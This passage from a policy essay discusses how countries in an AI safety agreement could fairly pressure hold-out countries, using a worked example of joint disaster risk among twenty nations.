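The protections in the EU treaty and the Montreal Protocol could make domination less likely. Outsiders could join the discussions, enter later on published terms, and avoid penalties by showing that they protect foreigners as well as members do. Members could pay part of the cost for poorer countries. They should apply the externality test to their own penalties. If closing their markets would seriously harm people in the country that stays out, members need to show that doing so prevents something worse, and they should lift the penalty once the danger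 has passed. Someone other than the members' governments should judge whether these conditions are met, though no such body exists yet for AI.

Even with these protections, a small country could fairly complain that the members punish it while sparing the United States. In the earlier example of twenty countries with independent risks, the one that dropped its safeguards had a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster. Suppose that this country is large, and that a small hold-out has a 0.5% chance, while the other eighteen still have 0.1% each. The joint risk is then 7.2% a year. If the small hold-out adopted the safeguards and reduced its chance to 0.1%, the joint risk would fall to 6.8%. If a disaster costs $10 trillion, that reduction is still worth about $37 billion a year, so the large country's refusal doesn't excuse the small one. But most of the danger would remain whatever the small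 country did, so the members should offer it help before they threaten it, and shouldn't expect punishing it to make them much safer.
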